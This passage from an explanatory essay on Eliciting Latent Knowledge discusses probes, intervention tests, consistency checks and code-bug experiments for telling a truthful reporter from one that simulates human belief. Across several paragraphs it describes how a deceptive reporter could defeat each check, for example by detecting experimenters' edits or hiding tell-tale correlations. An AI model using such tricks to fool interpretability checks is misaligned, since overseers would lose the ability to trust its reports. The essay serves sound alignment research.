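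A causal check alone won't distinguish what a model knows from its representation of what humans believe. *MechELK* (2026) uses interventions to separate latent knowledge from spurious correlation, and reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive. But a representation of human belief is not a spurious correlation, since the model uses it.

Attempts to design checks that a human simulator would fail have met similar difficulties. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked, held a contest for solutions to ELK and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals, several of which resemble the tests discussed here, and gives a way for a bad reporter to defeat each one.

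One approach is to reward reporters whose answers vary more between situations that produce the same video. Suppose the diamond is safe in one situation, and in another a thief has taken it and faked the video. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while a direct translator distinguishes them. But a bad reporter could also earn the reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, so its answers would vary for reasons unrelated to the truth. An evidence test that checks the direction of each change would catch this, but only where the experimenter knows the truth.

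Another family uses interventions. Trainers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that reverses the reporter's answer, run the rest of the computation, and see whether the reporter's answers to other questions change sensibly. A bad reporter could check one fixed part of the state for signs of editing. If it found an edit, it would decode which hypothetical situation the trainers had in mind and answer as a person imagining that situation would.

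Consistency checks have the same weakness. A reporter under pressure to look consistent may learn to tell consistent stories.

These tricks require a flexible reporter trained to pass the checks. A linear probe on an ordinary model can't decode an experimenter's edits, so the counterexamples are mainly a reason not to use the tests as training targets. The direction for human belief is a more immediate problem because it doesn't depend on these tricks.

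Reading from an earlier layer doesn't remove the problem either, because a predictor could represent what people will believe before it represents what happened. Christiano and colleagues considered favoring reporters that rely on early parts of the computation, since a model might have to work out what happened before it can work out what people will think happened. In their counterexample, a robber fakes the camera picture first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is showing a false picture, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will take it.

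### Separating the model's view from ours

The most direct evidence would come from cases where people would be wrong and the model has enough information to be right. Film reviews can't provide this evidence, since any reader can tell whether a review is positive. Most of the experiments on cities, science facts and translations have the same limitation.

Two earlier findings show that models can represent belief separately from fact. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on two 7-billion-parameter models reading short stories. The probes could recover both what a character believed and what an all-seeing observer would believe, and were generally better at the observer's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their truth direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction separating claims people in a past era believed from claims they thought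 false. But a present-day reader knows the facts in both settings, so a direction for what such a reader believes would have produced the same results as a direction for truth.

The experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, which use fictional people, come closer to separating what the model knows from what a human believes. A judge who saw only a person's name could not know their favorite food, so a readout that gives the right food is not simulating that judge. It might still reflect what the writer of the training documents believed.

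Computer code offers a better test, because running it reveals the truth even where reviewers make mistakes. An experimenter would collect programs that work but look wrong, and programs that look right but contain a subtle bug. The experimenter would also need evidence that the model detects the bug, because even a direction for truth would miss a bug that the model hadn't detected. If the model correctly predicts the faulty output when the bug takes effect, that would be a good sign. Christiano and colleagues similarly think a model is most likely to know its answer is wrong when it denies that an event occurred but correctly predicts the event's consequences.

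An intervention could then separate the two explanations. Researchers could give the model a program with a hidden bug, flip the reading, and have the model predict both what the program will print and what a reviewer will write about it.

| | Direction tracks whether the code works | Direction tracks what the reviewer believes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before the flip | Faulty | Correct |
| Predicted program output after the flip | Changes to that of a working program | Stays faulty |
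| Predicted review after the flip | Still approves | Becomes critical |

This design applies the criterion about the loss to a representation of the truth, which should improve predictions of what programs do, and to a representation of human belief, which should improve predictions of what people write about those programs.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a statistical sign of a human simulator that can be checked without knowing the truth in each case. Suppose the diamond looks safe in half of a large set of runs. The camera is actually faked in 49% of the runs and the vault stops the thief in 1%, independently of each other. A person who doesn't understand the method of tampering considers the two explanations equally likely whenever the diamond looks safe. A human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of the runs and a successful defense in about 25%, but almost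 never both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of runs. A direct translator would not show this pattern. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter trained against this check could learn to hide the correlation by adjusting its answers.

Success on any set of hard cases rules out only simulators of people who would get those cases wrong. A direction that avoids an ordinary reviewer's mistakes might still track what a careful expert with good tools would conclude. The Alignment Research Center describes this problem for proposals that train a reporter on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators in the hope that it will learn to report the truth. The reporter may instead learn to simulate an evaluator who is better than any in its training data but can still be fooled.

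The model also may not represent the true answer to a given question separately from what people say about it. If every text in its training data repeats the same mistake and nothing else in the data depends on the fact, representing the truth would not have lowered its loss. The best facts to test are therefore ones that people get wrong but that affect the training data in other ways, such as the output of a program or the result of a measurement.
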